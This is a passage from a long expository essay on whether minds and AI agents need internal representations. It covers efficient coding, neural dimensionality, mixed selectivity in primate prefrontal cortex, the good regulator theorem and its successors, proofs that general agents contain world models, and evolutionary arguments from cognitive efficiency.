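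Ho and colleagues found the ideal simplification by trying all 128 sets of obstacles and planning with each. They did not suggest that people do this, and doing so would defeat the purpose of simplifying. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that working out exactly how useful it is to include an obstacle requires planning with the full maze, which takes more computation than including every obstacle from the start. In their alternative, a person imagines a route through a nearly empty maze and looks at the real one just ahead of each imagined step. If an obstacle is in the way, the person adds it and plans again from there. Obstacles that have not mattered for a while fade from memory.

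Chen and colleagues tested both models on the maze data and on a new task in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of bumpers. The numbers are correlations between each model's predictions and what people did.

| Behaviour | Just-in-time model | Ideal simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for obstacles in mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovering hidden obstacles with a mouse, one set of mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
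| The same, another set of mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Memory for bumpers (220 people) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Memory for bumpers chosen to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The last row is the most informative because the two models often make nearly the same predictions in the other rows. In that experiment, some bumpers were certain to touch the ball but didn't affect where it landed, while others had a large effect but touched it only about half the time. People remembered the bumpers that touched the ball, whether or not they affected where it landed. Their summaries were therefore not the best possible for the task, though they took little computation to build. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model also kept fewer objects on average than the ideal simplification.

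Both tasks were simple, with a few relevant objects in a still scene that stayed in view during planning. A person who can look again at any moment does not need to store much, so it is unclear how far the result extends to a moving crowd or a remembered city.

People also compress their plans. In *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018) analysed instructions that 164 people without programming experience wrote to guide a robot across a grid and switch on the grid's lights. Some participants could store a sequence of instructions and reuse it with a single command. In one puzzle, the shortest route takes 46 actions and at least 29 instructions to write. A more repetitive route takes 87 actions but only 22 instructions. Participants who could store sequences wrote shorter programs than the others and sent the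 robot on longer routes, even when they weren't asked to be brief.

Part of this may be laziness, since a short program takes less dragging and dropping. But laziness doesn't explain the choices of participants who had to write out every action. In two of three puzzles, those given no instructions about length chose more repetitive routes than those paid to be brief, although the repetitive routes took more writing. Sanborn and colleagues think that a patterned route is easier to remember. These people compressed the policy. Like Bellman and Dreyfus's polynomials, a short program can save memory without shortening the input.

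### Barlow's change of mind

The idea that the brain compresses its input predates these experiments. The American psychologist Fred Attneave suggested in 1954 that perception removes redundancy, and in 1961 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory pathways do this by recoding messages with little loss of information. This hypothesis is now called efficient coding. A message is redundant to the extent that one part of it can be predicted from another. Suppose two neighbouring light receptors are each on half the time and agree on 89 per cent of occasions. Reporting both takes two bits, but the pair carries only about 1.5 bits of information, because the second report can usually be predicted from the first.

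The idea that brains encode what they perceive efficiently has had clear successes close to the sense organs. In 1981 Simon Laughlin measured the contrasts a blowfly meets in its surroundings and compared them with the responses of cells just behind its light receptors. The cells were most sensitive in the range of contrasts the fly meets most often. As a result, they used all their response levels about equally, which lets a cell with a limited range carry the most information.

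Forty years after his original proposal, Barlow wrote that he had been wrong to emphasize compression and economy in the number of neurons, but right that redundancy was important. Economy in neurons is hard to reconcile with the anatomy of the visual system. Each human eye sends about a million nerve fibres towards the brain, and the primary visual cortex, which receives most of their signals, has more than 100 million neurons on each side. Barlow now argued that the brain needs to know the regularities in its input in order to exploit them. If one of the two receptors fails, a brain that knows they usually agree can still get the right answer from the other 89 per cent of the time. Such regularities also reveal which features belong to the same object and what is likely to happen next.

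The extra neurons can change the form of the information the optic nerve delivers about the scene, but they can't add to it. Efficient coding in Barlow's original sense was also meant to lose very little information, unlike the forager's summary, which drops 17 of 20 cues.

### Compression for a task

Brain imaging gives some evidence of the forager's kind of compression. In 2020 Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love scanned people while they learned to sort pictures of insects that varied in three features. Different rules required attention to one, two or all three. The researchers counted how many patterns of activity they needed to account for most of the variation in each brain region. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside of the front of the brain, the number fell during learning, and fell further for simpler rules. People whose activity compressed more also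 attended more selectively to the features that mattered. However, each point in a scan averages over a very large number of neurons, and the average may hide differences between them.

D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2024), in *The geometry of efficient codes*, used artificial networks to work out how compression should affect internal states. The networks learned to reconstruct small images of two vertical bars, one in the upper half and one in the lower, each in one of 13 positions. The researchers limited how much information the internal state could carry. At the highest limit, the network kept the position of each bar in a separate channel. At the lowest, less than half a bit, the states clustered around four typical images, with each bar either on the left or on the right.

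When images with the lower bar on the left were ten times as common in training as the rest, the low-capacity network stopped keeping track of the lower bar in the rare images and drew it on the left wherever it was. When a network also had to sort the images into two classes, low capacity reduced its representations to two clusters, one for each class. D'Amato and colleagues hope researchers can work backwards from distortions like these in the brain to the goals that produced them. They did not try this with neural data, and combining several goals produced mixtures of distortions that would be hard to separate.

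### The XOR problem

Reducing the number of dimensions can make a decision harder to make. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a monkey sees a colour and then a shape. A blue square or a green diamond means a reward is coming, and a blue diamond or a green square means it isn't.

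Let x be 1 for blue and −1 for green, and let y be 1 for a square and −1 for a diamond. Suppose a brain cell tries to detect the rewarded pairs by adding up the two signals with weights a and b and firing if the total exceeds a threshold t. Such a weighted sum with a threshold is called a linear readout, and it is a rough description of what a single neuron can do with its inputs. For the cell to fire for both rewarded pairs, it needs

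a + b > t and −a − b > t.

Adding these gives 0 > 2t, so t must be negative. To stay silent for the other two pairs, it needs

a − b < t and −a + b < t,

and adding these gives 0 < 2t, so t must be positive. No choice of weights works. On a graph, the four pairs are the corners of a square with the rewarded ones diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates one diagonal from the other.

Now suppose another cell responds to the combination, with a signal z = xy. This is 1 for both rewarded pairs and −1 for the others, so a simple readout can solve the problem using z alone. The population has gone from two dimensions to three without gaining any information, because z can be calculated from x and y.

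The advantage grows with the number of features. If the shapes also come in two widths, there are eight possible stimuli and 35 ways to divide them into two equal groups. A linear readout of colour, shape and width as separate signals can make only seven of these divisions. If the population also has cells that respond to enough combinations of features, its responses to the eight stimuli span seven dimensions, and a linear readout can make all 35. An animal that doesn't yet know which rule applies could then read out the answer under any of them.

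Neuroscientists say that neurons that respond to combinations in this way have nonlinear mixed selectivity. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found it in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember the order of two objects under changing task instructions. The population's activity was high-dimensional, but its dimension fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The identity of the objects could still be read from the activity on those trials, so the information was apparently still there but no longer in a useful format.

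D'Amato and colleagues' networks show expansion and compression in a single system. In one task, the networks reported whether two bars lined up, which a linear readout cannot do from the bars' positions. A network with plenty of capacity kept the positions and added a channel that responded only when the bars lined up. A network with little capacity had only that channel.

### From many dimensions to few

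Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques over five weeks, starting on the day the animals first met the rule. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still. They showed that they were learning by looking away, which ended the trial, more often when no reward was coming.

In the early sessions, linear readouts could recover the colour, the shape and the XOR combination from the neurons' activity, and individual cells responded to random mixtures of the three. By the end, the combination was still as easy to recover, but colour and shape were harder to recover, and so was the shape's width, which never affected the reward. The average accuracy over all 35 divisions had also fallen. The cells' activity had moved towards the pattern that, by Wójcik and colleagues' calculation, does the task best with the least total firing.

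A signal for the combination might only reflect an expectation of juice. To rule this out, Wójcik and colleagues introduced two new colours that followed the same rule and looked at activity before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming. The neurons again went from mixed responses to simpler ones. After learning, a readout trained on the old colours also worked on the new ones, so the compressed code had generalised.

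These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Wójcik and colleagues' monkeys learned one rule whose irrelevant feature never became relevant. Many other studies, including Rigotti's, trained animals in stages or switched between tasks, which gives the brain a reason to keep distinctions it isn't currently using. Two monkeys and one kind of rule are limited evidence for a general account of learning, although Wójcik and colleagues found a similar shift when they reanalysed older recordings from a different task.

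### Two meanings of dimension

The strongest evidence for high-dimensional codes comes from vision. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues published recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at 2,800 photographs. They ranked the dimensions of the activity by how much of the variation each accounted for, and found that the nth dimension accounted for roughly 1/n as much as the first. If that pattern held exactly over 2,800 dimensions, the first ten would account for only 34 per cent of the variation, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 1,800. Stringer and colleagues also proved that if the variation declined much more slowly than this, tiny changes in a picture would produce large changes in the response. The mouse's visual cortex seems to use about as many dimensions as it can while still responding similarly to similar pictures.

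This seems to contradict the idea that the brain compresses images, but whether it does depends on what "dimension" means. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, separates the intrinsic dimension of the activity from its embedding dimension, the number of straight axes needed to contain it. A page folded into a paper crane still has an intrinsic dimension of two, but its embedding dimension is three. Perich's neural example is grid cells, which help a rat keep track of where it is. The activity of a few hundred grid cells has an embedding dimension of about six, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because it lies on the surface of a doughnut, where two variables specify any point.

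Stringer and colleagues' own experiments fit this distinction. They also showed the mice simplified pictures in which only a few variables changed. For pictures with four variables, their theory allows the variation along the nth dimension to decline as slowly as 1/n^1.5. At that limit, capturing 95 per cent of the variation would take roughly 140 embedding dimensions, although four numbers would identify the picture.

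A code's embedding dimension is also a poor guide to how much information the code keeps, because the dimension can be high when the code compresses heavily and low when it hardly compresses at all. Suppose 100 neurons track the angle of the cup on its turntable, and each fires only within its own 3.6-degree slice. Their activity spans 99 dimensions, but it has an intrinsic dimension of one and carries at most 6.6 bits. One neuron with 100 distinguishable firing rates could carry as much on a single axis.

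The distinction doesn't settle every disagreement. Perich takes no position on whether any particular brain area has a low or a high dimension, but expects both numbers to be higher than early studies suggested, because those studies relied on a few simple laboratory tasks. Rigotti's and Wójcik's results both concern what a linear readout can recover, so the difference between them has to come from the animals' training, not from origami. Wójcik and colleagues' recordings, in which the signal for width faded, come closest to showing that neurons had discarded something. But they covered only prefrontal cells, and the monkeys' visual cortex may have registered the width of every shape to the end.

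## Must every intelligent system have internal representations?

The experiments so far concern particular networks, people and monkeys, so they don't settle whether a capable system could manage without internal representations. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2020) argued in *The physics of representation* that none could. In his account, an organism has to approximate the function that relates each state of the world to the best action in order to act well. There are too many states to memorize, and the organism can generalize from familiar states to new ones only if it has some structure that matches the structure of the world. Poldrack identifies this structure with representations, which he defines as patterns of activity that bear a systematic relationship to the external world and play a causal role in behaviour.

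### Too much to memorize

Poldrack illustrates the function with a photograph of his cat. If the task is to describe the picture, the right output is "That's Coco the cat, wearing a hat." Anything that responds to its surroundings, even a cistern float, computes some function in this sense, so describing behaviour this way implies nothing about what is inside the system. The argument depends on how a system could come to have the right function.

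One way to learn is to try actions in each state and remember what worked. A photograph of 1,434 × 1,076 pixels has about 1.5 million pixels, each of which can take 256 grey levels. A learner that had to cover every possible photograph of this size would need 256^1,542,984 samples, a number with about 3.7 million digits. Poldrack notes that producing all these images at one per nanosecond would take many orders of magnitude longer than the time since the Big Bang.

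Nearly all of these images would look like random noise, and no camera will ever take them. Poldrack accepts this and attributes it to the laws of physics. The count therefore greatly overstates the number of images a learner has to deal with, but a lookup table would still be too large even with a corrected count. If the scenes in front of the camera differed in only 20 ways, such as the cat's position, its pose and the direction of the light, with ten settings for each, there would still be 10^20 possible scenes.

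Another worry is that the number of dimensions a stimulus has depends on how it is described. One could describe the greenhouse's 20 instruments as a single one-dimensional instrument with 10^20 settings. Poldrack grants the point in principle but replies that any sensory system good enough to be useful has a great many inputs. The human retina has well over 100 million light receptors, and even a fruit fly has about 5,600. If the fly's receptors could only be on or off, they would have about 10^1,686 possible patterns, and a fly that registered a thousand patterns a second for two months would see about 5 billion. The reply succeeds against the lookup table, because relabelling the variables does not change the number of patterns.

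Poldrack allows one exception in a footnote, where he says that some habits may rely on lookup-table learning. But this exception is limited, because he also points out that such a learner can do well on a simple problem, like choosing among slot machines, only if a researcher has already given it the right description of its inputs and outputs. A commuter may turn left at the church out of habit, but the habit is easy to store only because the commuter's brain recognizes the church from any angle and in any weather.

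### Structure that is not a state

The fly needs some way to treat new patterns like old ones. Poldrack is right that an inductive bias matching the true structure of the world would provide one. If someone rotates the photograph by three degrees and shifts it three pixels down, it still shows the same cat, but a lookup table has no entry for the new version. A learner that assumes objects stay the same under small shifts and rotations can recognize the cat at once.

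Poldrack concludes from this that the fly needs a structured representation of the visual world. But a rule can match the structure of the world without creating any state that stands for something. A fly could steer towards light by adding up the signals from the receptors that face left, subtracting the signals from those that face right, and turning left if the result is positive and right if it is negative. This rule needs 5,600 weights, one for each receptor, all either 1 or −1. It responds to all 10^1,686 patterns, usually sensibly, because light from the left falls mainly on receptors that face left. The only state between the receptors and the turn is the sum, which is just the command to turn.

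Weight sharing in image networks is a more realistic case. Suppose a layer computes one value for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 greyscale image. If every value depends on every pixel, the layer needs about 2.5 billion weights. If each value depends only on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, it needs about 450,000, and if all the patches also share the same weights, it needs nine. The assumptions of locality and symmetry together cut the number of weights by a factor of about 280 million, yet the network has no state that takes one value when either assumption holds and another when it fails.

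Poldrack could reply that the nine weights represent the world's symmetry only by widening his definition, because weights are not patterns of activity. A wider definition would include too much. For example, a fish's streamlined body matches the way water flows and helps the fish swim, but hardly anyone would say that the body represents water.

The paper gives two accounts of where the inductive bias comes from. In its discussion of image networks, the architecture supplies the bias, and the representations result from it. In its conclusion, representations give the organism its bias. A need for bias would mean a need for representations only if the second account were right, and weight sharing is evidence for the first.

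A better defence of Poldrack is that hard tasks take many steps, and the intermediate results have to be about something. Units in the middle layers of trained image networks do respond selectively to floppy ears and dogs' faces. Poldrack argues that such states really function as representations, which Anderson and Champion dispute. Either way, the evidence comes from networks that people happen to have built, so it makes representations a likely solution to object recognition without ruling out others. Poldrack also grants that in the study of movement, researchers have gained more insight by describing how neural activity changes over time than by asking what it represents. He regards this as a fact about which explanations are useful, not about whether representations exist.

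### The good regulator theorem

A proof could rule out the alternatives that examples leave open. The best-known attempt at one is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), published 50 years before Poldrack's paper. Conant and Ashby claimed that any successful regulator must model the system it regulates. As a corollary, they concluded that a living brain, as far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

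Their setting has three variables. The system is in some state S, the regulator produces an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). The regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, which means that it makes the outcome as predictable as it can. The proof treats the regulator as choosing its action on the basis of S itself, so it assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. The theorem then states that the simplest optimal regulator obeys

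R = h(S)

for some function h, so that it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby count any such regulator as a model of the system.

The proof relies on the fact that moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy. Suppose the weather outside the greenhouse is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and the controller keeps the air at 20 degrees on mild and hot days. On cold days it heats half the time and otherwise lets the air fall to 10 degrees. The outcome is then 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and 10 degrees with probability 1/6, an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the controller always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero. By the same reasoning, no optimal regulator produces two outcomes from the same state. It may still choose at random between two heaters that produce the same outcome. Conant and Ashby concede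 that such a regulator is optimal without being a model, but set it aside as "unnecessarily complex". Without the random choice, the regulator's action is a function of the state.

The weakness is that the definition of a model allows a constant function. Suppose the greenhouse has a heater so powerful that, left on full, it brings the air to a cut-off temperature of 60 degrees in any weather. A controller that never turns it off always takes the same action and has an outcome entropy of zero. By the definition it is a good regulator and a model of the weather, although it ignores the weather and kills the plants. The 2024 essay *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* objects that low entropy need not be useful and that a regulator which ignores the system cannot sensibly be called a model of it. Conant and Ashby themselves reviewed many possible meanings of "model"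 and remarked that one could assert practically anything and "then ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", but they thought their own definition marked out a case worth stating.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but changes what counts as a model. In this paper, an agent regulates successfully if there is a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with it. Suppose a thermostat's set pairs "heater on" with temperatures from 19 to 23 degrees and "heater off" with 21 to 25. While the heater is on, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19 and 23 degrees.

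Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. Whatever the agent does and senses, its next belief includes every condition that someone reasoning correctly from the previous belief would still think possible. The proof shows that never leaving the set and updating consistently are the same condition. The theorem applies to every regulator, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop has one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, which never changes, whereas a detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that track the evidence. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and that different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same agent. Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) bases a newer necessity claim on description length, the length of the shortest program that would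 produce a given record. Part of that result is also an as-if claim, that the regulator behaves as if it minimized the description length of what it regulates.

### When memory is limited

Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby showed at most that a good regulator is equivalent to one that works out the state of the system and then acts on it. The regulator itself might not work this way. Wentworth adds conditions, including a limit on memory, that force the regulator itself to contain a model.

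Suppose the forager passes a bush at dawn and has to decide in the evening whether to walk back to it. The bush holds either ten berries or none, and based on what it saw at dawn, the probability of ten berries is p. The walk is worthwhile if it uses less energy than 10p berries provide. If the walk always uses the energy of five berries, the forager only has to remember whether p is above one half, which takes one bit. If the walk could use the energy of anywhere from zero to ten berries, and the forager learns the amount only in the evening, it has to remember p itself. A forager that stored the same thing for p = 0.6 and p = 0.7 would choose wrongly in one of the two cases whenever the walk used the energy of 6.5 berries.

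The general theorem has four conditions. First, the regulator makes the best possible decisions. Second, it receives information in two stages, so it must carry something over from the first to the second. Third, it stores as little as it can without making its decisions worse. Fourth, the later information can set it many different problems, enough that for any two different probability distributions over the system's states, the best responses to some problem differ. Under these conditions, the stored state M must correspond one to one with the probability distribution over the system's states given the earlier information. This distribution is the same kind of belief state that Shai and colleagues looked for in their networks.

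Two dawns that differ only in birdsong give the same p and require the same decisions in the evening, so a forager short of memory must not store the difference. If two dawns give different values of p, some evening will require different decisions, so the forager must store something different for each. M therefore distinguishes two dawns if and only if they give different values of p.

The theorem assumes perfect decisions and minimal memory, which are strong assumptions that no brain or trained network meets exactly. A forager with more memory than it needs could remember every detail of the dawn and choose just as well. Without the minimal memory assumption, the theorem would still guarantee that M contains enough information to work out p, but M could be a complete recording of the dawn.

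The theorem also doesn't determine whether M is an estimate of what is on the bush or an instruction about walking. Each value of p matches exactly one rule for the evening, so a memory that corresponds to p = 0.65 corresponds equally well to "walk if the cost is below 6.5 berries". The proof depends on this match. But the forager might have other decisions to make, such as whether to bring a companion or guard the bush overnight. The same p settles all of them, and describing M as an estimate explains why the instructions fit together. This is a good reason to prefer that description, but it comes from the range of decisions, not from the saving in memory.

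### World models in general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a system with many goals needs a model even if it has plenty of memory, though this result needs careful interpretation. They contrast it with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. They also wanted to avoid the weakness in Conant and Ashby's theorem, since they do not think that acting predictably is meaningful evidence of a model.

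The agent moves among a finite number of states and always knows which state it is in. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

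Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. By asking the agent to pursue suitable goals and watching its choices, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives the largest possible error when P is one half.

| Depth of goals | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
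| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that usually fails must carry accurate information about its environment if it achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals. Rare events are an exception because the error bound can exceed the event's probability. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

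In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose shaking a certain branch brings down fruit 30 per cent of the time. The forager can pursue the goal that fruit falls at most r times in ten shakes, which requires going left first, or the goal that it falls more than r times, which requires going right first. It then shakes the branch ten times. It cannot influence the result, so it can only pick the likelier goal at the start. When r is 2, the probability of "at most r" is 38 per cent, and a perfect forager goes right. When r is 3, the probability is 65 per cent, and it goes left. An observer who raises r one step at a time sees the switch at 3 and infers a probability of about 3 in 10. More shakes give a finer estimate. An imperfect forager may switch in the wrong place (with δ = 0.4 it could do so at 2), so the error in the estimate depends on δ. Repeating the procedure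 for every state and action gives the complete set of probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

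A second theorem in the paper limits the first. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the value of P, so watching it reveals nothing about P. The steering fly could be such an agent. The need for a model therefore comes from goals that take several steps.

The assumption of competence may already contain much of the theorem's conclusion. The goals in the proof are in effect bets on how often something will happen, and an agent that bets well on every event has to know the odds. The theorem is still informative because it covers every kind of agent, including those whose designers never meant them to have a model. Any training method that produces this competence must also encode the odds in the agent's choices.

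### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem requires an agent that never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions. For agents that act at random, the observer looks for the value of r at which the agent becomes more likely to go left than right. The failure rate δ must now be below one half, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two goals, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices.

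The extension to hidden states seems too strong, because it covers even an agent that receives the same observation in every state and so can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the theorem still holds because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action there, as often as the goal requires. A blindfolded forager can wander until it has shaken the branch ten times, without ever noticing that it has done so. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, between left and right.

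Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, a forager to which everything looks the same can be optimal while knowing nothing about the environment. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false. It isn't obvious whether an animal's goals should be stated in terms of true states or observations, because an animal can learn only through its senses, but whether it eats depends on whether food is actually there.

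Cifuentes also showed that an agent reveals the probabilities even if it is competent at only a much smaller set of goals. For example, a forager might choose between the goal that fruit falls on the next shake and the goal that the next k shakes all fail. If the chance of fruit is 30 per cent, the chance of three failures in a row is 34 per cent and the chance of four is 24 per cent. A perfect forager would therefore choose three failures over fruit on the next shake, but fruit over four failures. These two choices alone place the probability of fruit between about 0.28 and 0.32.

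### Is a recoverable model an internal representation?

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices encode a world model, but they are careful not to claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that the theorem shows what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The observer reads the model from the agent's behaviour without looking inside. Since internal activity produces the choices, the information must be somewhere in the agent, but it could be in any form.

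An agent could use a lookup table. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. For each one, the table could store the answer "left" or "right" for 50 values of r, which takes 100,000 one-bit entries. The row for a probability of 0.3 would contain 15 rights followed by 35 lefts. Anyone could recover the world model from this table as easily as from a sophisticated planner. Someone inclined to see representations will say that the number of rights represents the probability in a clumsy code, while a sceptic will say that the row contains only 50 answers. The theorem is consistent with both views.

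The switch from right to left can come in only 51 places, so six bits can replace the 50. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that must handle every goal cannot use a table. It must work out its answers from something far smaller, and a stored estimate of each probability would be enough. The case for an internal model is therefore strongest for an agent that is both very general and short of memory, but even there it falls short of proof, since other compact rules might yield the same answers.

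We can find out which arguments depend on efficiency by imagining a system with unlimited memory and experience. Poldrack's argument fails for such a system, which could use a lookup table. Wentworth's summary need not be short, because the system could store everything it had seen. The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes still hold, since they depend only on generality.

Generality can also make compression harder. The forager did well with eight states because it only wanted fruit. A forager competent at every goal would also need to know about birdsong, since one possible goal is that a bird calls at most three times in ten visits. All 4.4 trillion transition probabilities would matter again, not just the 256 in the fruit forager's summary. The general forager could still save memory by using regularities, such as birds calling regardless of whether the fruit is ripe, but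 it could not ignore the birds. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and they list the curse of dimensionality among the obstacles.

An internal representation must also be able to be wrong, but the theorem describes agents whose choices fit the real environment. An agent with mistaken ideas about the branch would choose badly and fail the test of competence. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for this case. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, accurate or not. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model, which is the point in dispute.

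Looking inside the agent might settle more. Lampinen and colleagues' criterion, for example, requires that altering an internal state change behaviour in the expected way. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test can be circular, because anyone who expects the agent to adapt sensibly to such alterations is already assuming that it has a causal model of its world.

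## Does efficiency explain why representation evolved?

The theorems about regulators and general agents do not prove that an intelligent system must have internal representations. Natural selection could still have favoured them if they made decisions more efficient. The philosopher Armin Schulz defends this view in *Efficient Cognition* (2018). He distinguishes reflexive from representational decision making. In reflexive decision making, a perception triggers a response directly, as when ants of the species *P. barbatus* start cleaning because they smell oleic acid. In representational decision making, the organism processes its perceptions further and responds to the result. For example, a person who receives a job offer combines it with other information before responding. Reflexes evolved first and still serve many species well, so Schulz asks what an organism gains from the extra processing.

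### Many perceptions, one response

An animal that relies on reflexes often has to connect many different perceptions to the same behaviour. In an essay first published in *Aeon*, Schulz (2018) gives the example of avoiding oncoming bicycles. The sight of a red bicycle, the sight of a blue one, the sound of a bell and the smell of rubber would each need a connection to stepping aside, and scooters and mopeds would need more. An organism that first works out that something large is approaching fast needs only one connection, from that internal state to the response.

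Schulz's fuller example, in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, is an ape deciding which coalition to join. A purely reflexive ape distinguishes an offer that five higher-ranking apes make with a hand gesture from the same offer made with an eye movement. It also distinguishes both from offers by seven lower-ranking apes, and it has to link every version to joining. Another ape could form one internal state when an attractive coalition is present and a second when somebody has made an offer, then combine the two and link the combination to joining.

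The saving depends on how many forms each part can take. Suppose there are ten kinds of attractive coalition and ten ways of making an offer. The reflexive ape needs 100 links, one for each combination. The other ape needs 21: ten links into the first state, ten into the second, and one rule linking the two states to joining. If the offer also had to come at a good moment, and ten different scenes counted as good moments, the totals would be 1,000 and 31. The reflexive ape's total grows exponentially with the number of conditions, which is the curse of dimensionality, while the other ape's grows by ten with each added condition.

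Schulz's numbers are smaller. In her review of the book, the philosopher Zoe Drayson (2018) cites a case in which an organism with 16 behavioural dispositions "to store and consider" can manage with eight. The forager likewise halves its table each time it drops a cue.

Schulz sees two benefits in the shorter list. It lets an organism adjust faster. If bicycles one day steer themselves around pedestrians, a person who steps aside for large, fast objects has one response to change instead of dozens. A simpler set of associations also probably needs less nervous tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain. He makes a similar argument about goals. An organism that has an explicit rule for what to do can compute its response and needs no table, much as Bellman and Dreyfus replaced their table with a formula.

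Schulz weighs these benefits against two drawbacks, which are that representational decisions tend to be slower and to take more attention and concentration. He expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks when the right behaviour depends on more than a few perceptual states, the organism can compute its response fairly easily, and the environment changes fairly often. An ape's social life meets all three conditions, because many perceptions are relevant, the group's membership changes, and the ape can usually take its time and consider only a few variables, such as its own rank and the size of the coalition. The ants don't meet the first condition, because one smell is enough to guide their behaviour. The bicycle example fits less well, because a pedestrian in its path has no time for a slower decision.

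### The same things, done better

The best-known philosophical explanations of why beliefs and desires evolved come from Kim Sterelny and Peter Godfrey-Smith. They argue that beliefs and desires make behaviour flexible in a way that reflexes do not, and that this helps animals in complex environments, where it is hard to tell what is going on. In *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010), Schulz replied that reflex-driven organisms can be just as flexible. In his view, representation evolved because it let organisms do the same things more efficiently.

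The philosopher Shannon Spaulding questioned this in an online exchange with Schulz, suggesting that some decisions arise only because an animal can represent its options. Schulz conceded that some causal decisions are hard to make by reflex. If an organism represents A as the cause of both B and C, it can see at once that it should act on A, not C, to get B. A reflexive organism would have to learn this by trial and error, though Schulz thinks a quick enough learner could mimic the result.

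Representation may give an organism new abilities or only make existing ones more efficient, depending partly on the size of the problem. An organism with 16 dispositions and one with eight can both behave well, but the second has fewer to maintain. If a situation can take 10 billion forms, however, an organism could never acquire a separate link for each, so needing fewer links would make good behaviour possible. Schulz's claim that organisms with and without representations can do the same things is most plausible for small problems, where representation also saves the least.

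### Counting links

The psychologist Andrew Whiten made a similar argument while asking whether apes understand what others see and know, or only respond to how others behave. Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, points out that an ape can recognize another's state of mind only by observing the other's behaviour and surroundings, so mind-reading has to be a special kind of behaviour-reading. He proposes treating a mental state as an intervening variable, a quantity that stands between a set of causes and a set of effects. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, explains that Whiten saw such a variable as a more efficient way to represent a complex network of stimuli and responses.

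An intermediate variable can reduce the number of links between inputs and outputs. If each of N inputs affects each of M outputs directly, there are N × M links. If every input affects a single intermediate variable, and that variable affects every output, there are N + M. Suppose three signs show that a rival knows about some food: it watched someone hide the food, it is facing the hiding place, and it is staying close by. An ape can respond by waiting, leaving, distracting the rival or calling an ally. Connecting each sign directly to each response takes 12 links, while connecting them through an internal state for "the rival knows" takes seven.

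| Inputs | Outputs | Direct links | Links through one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

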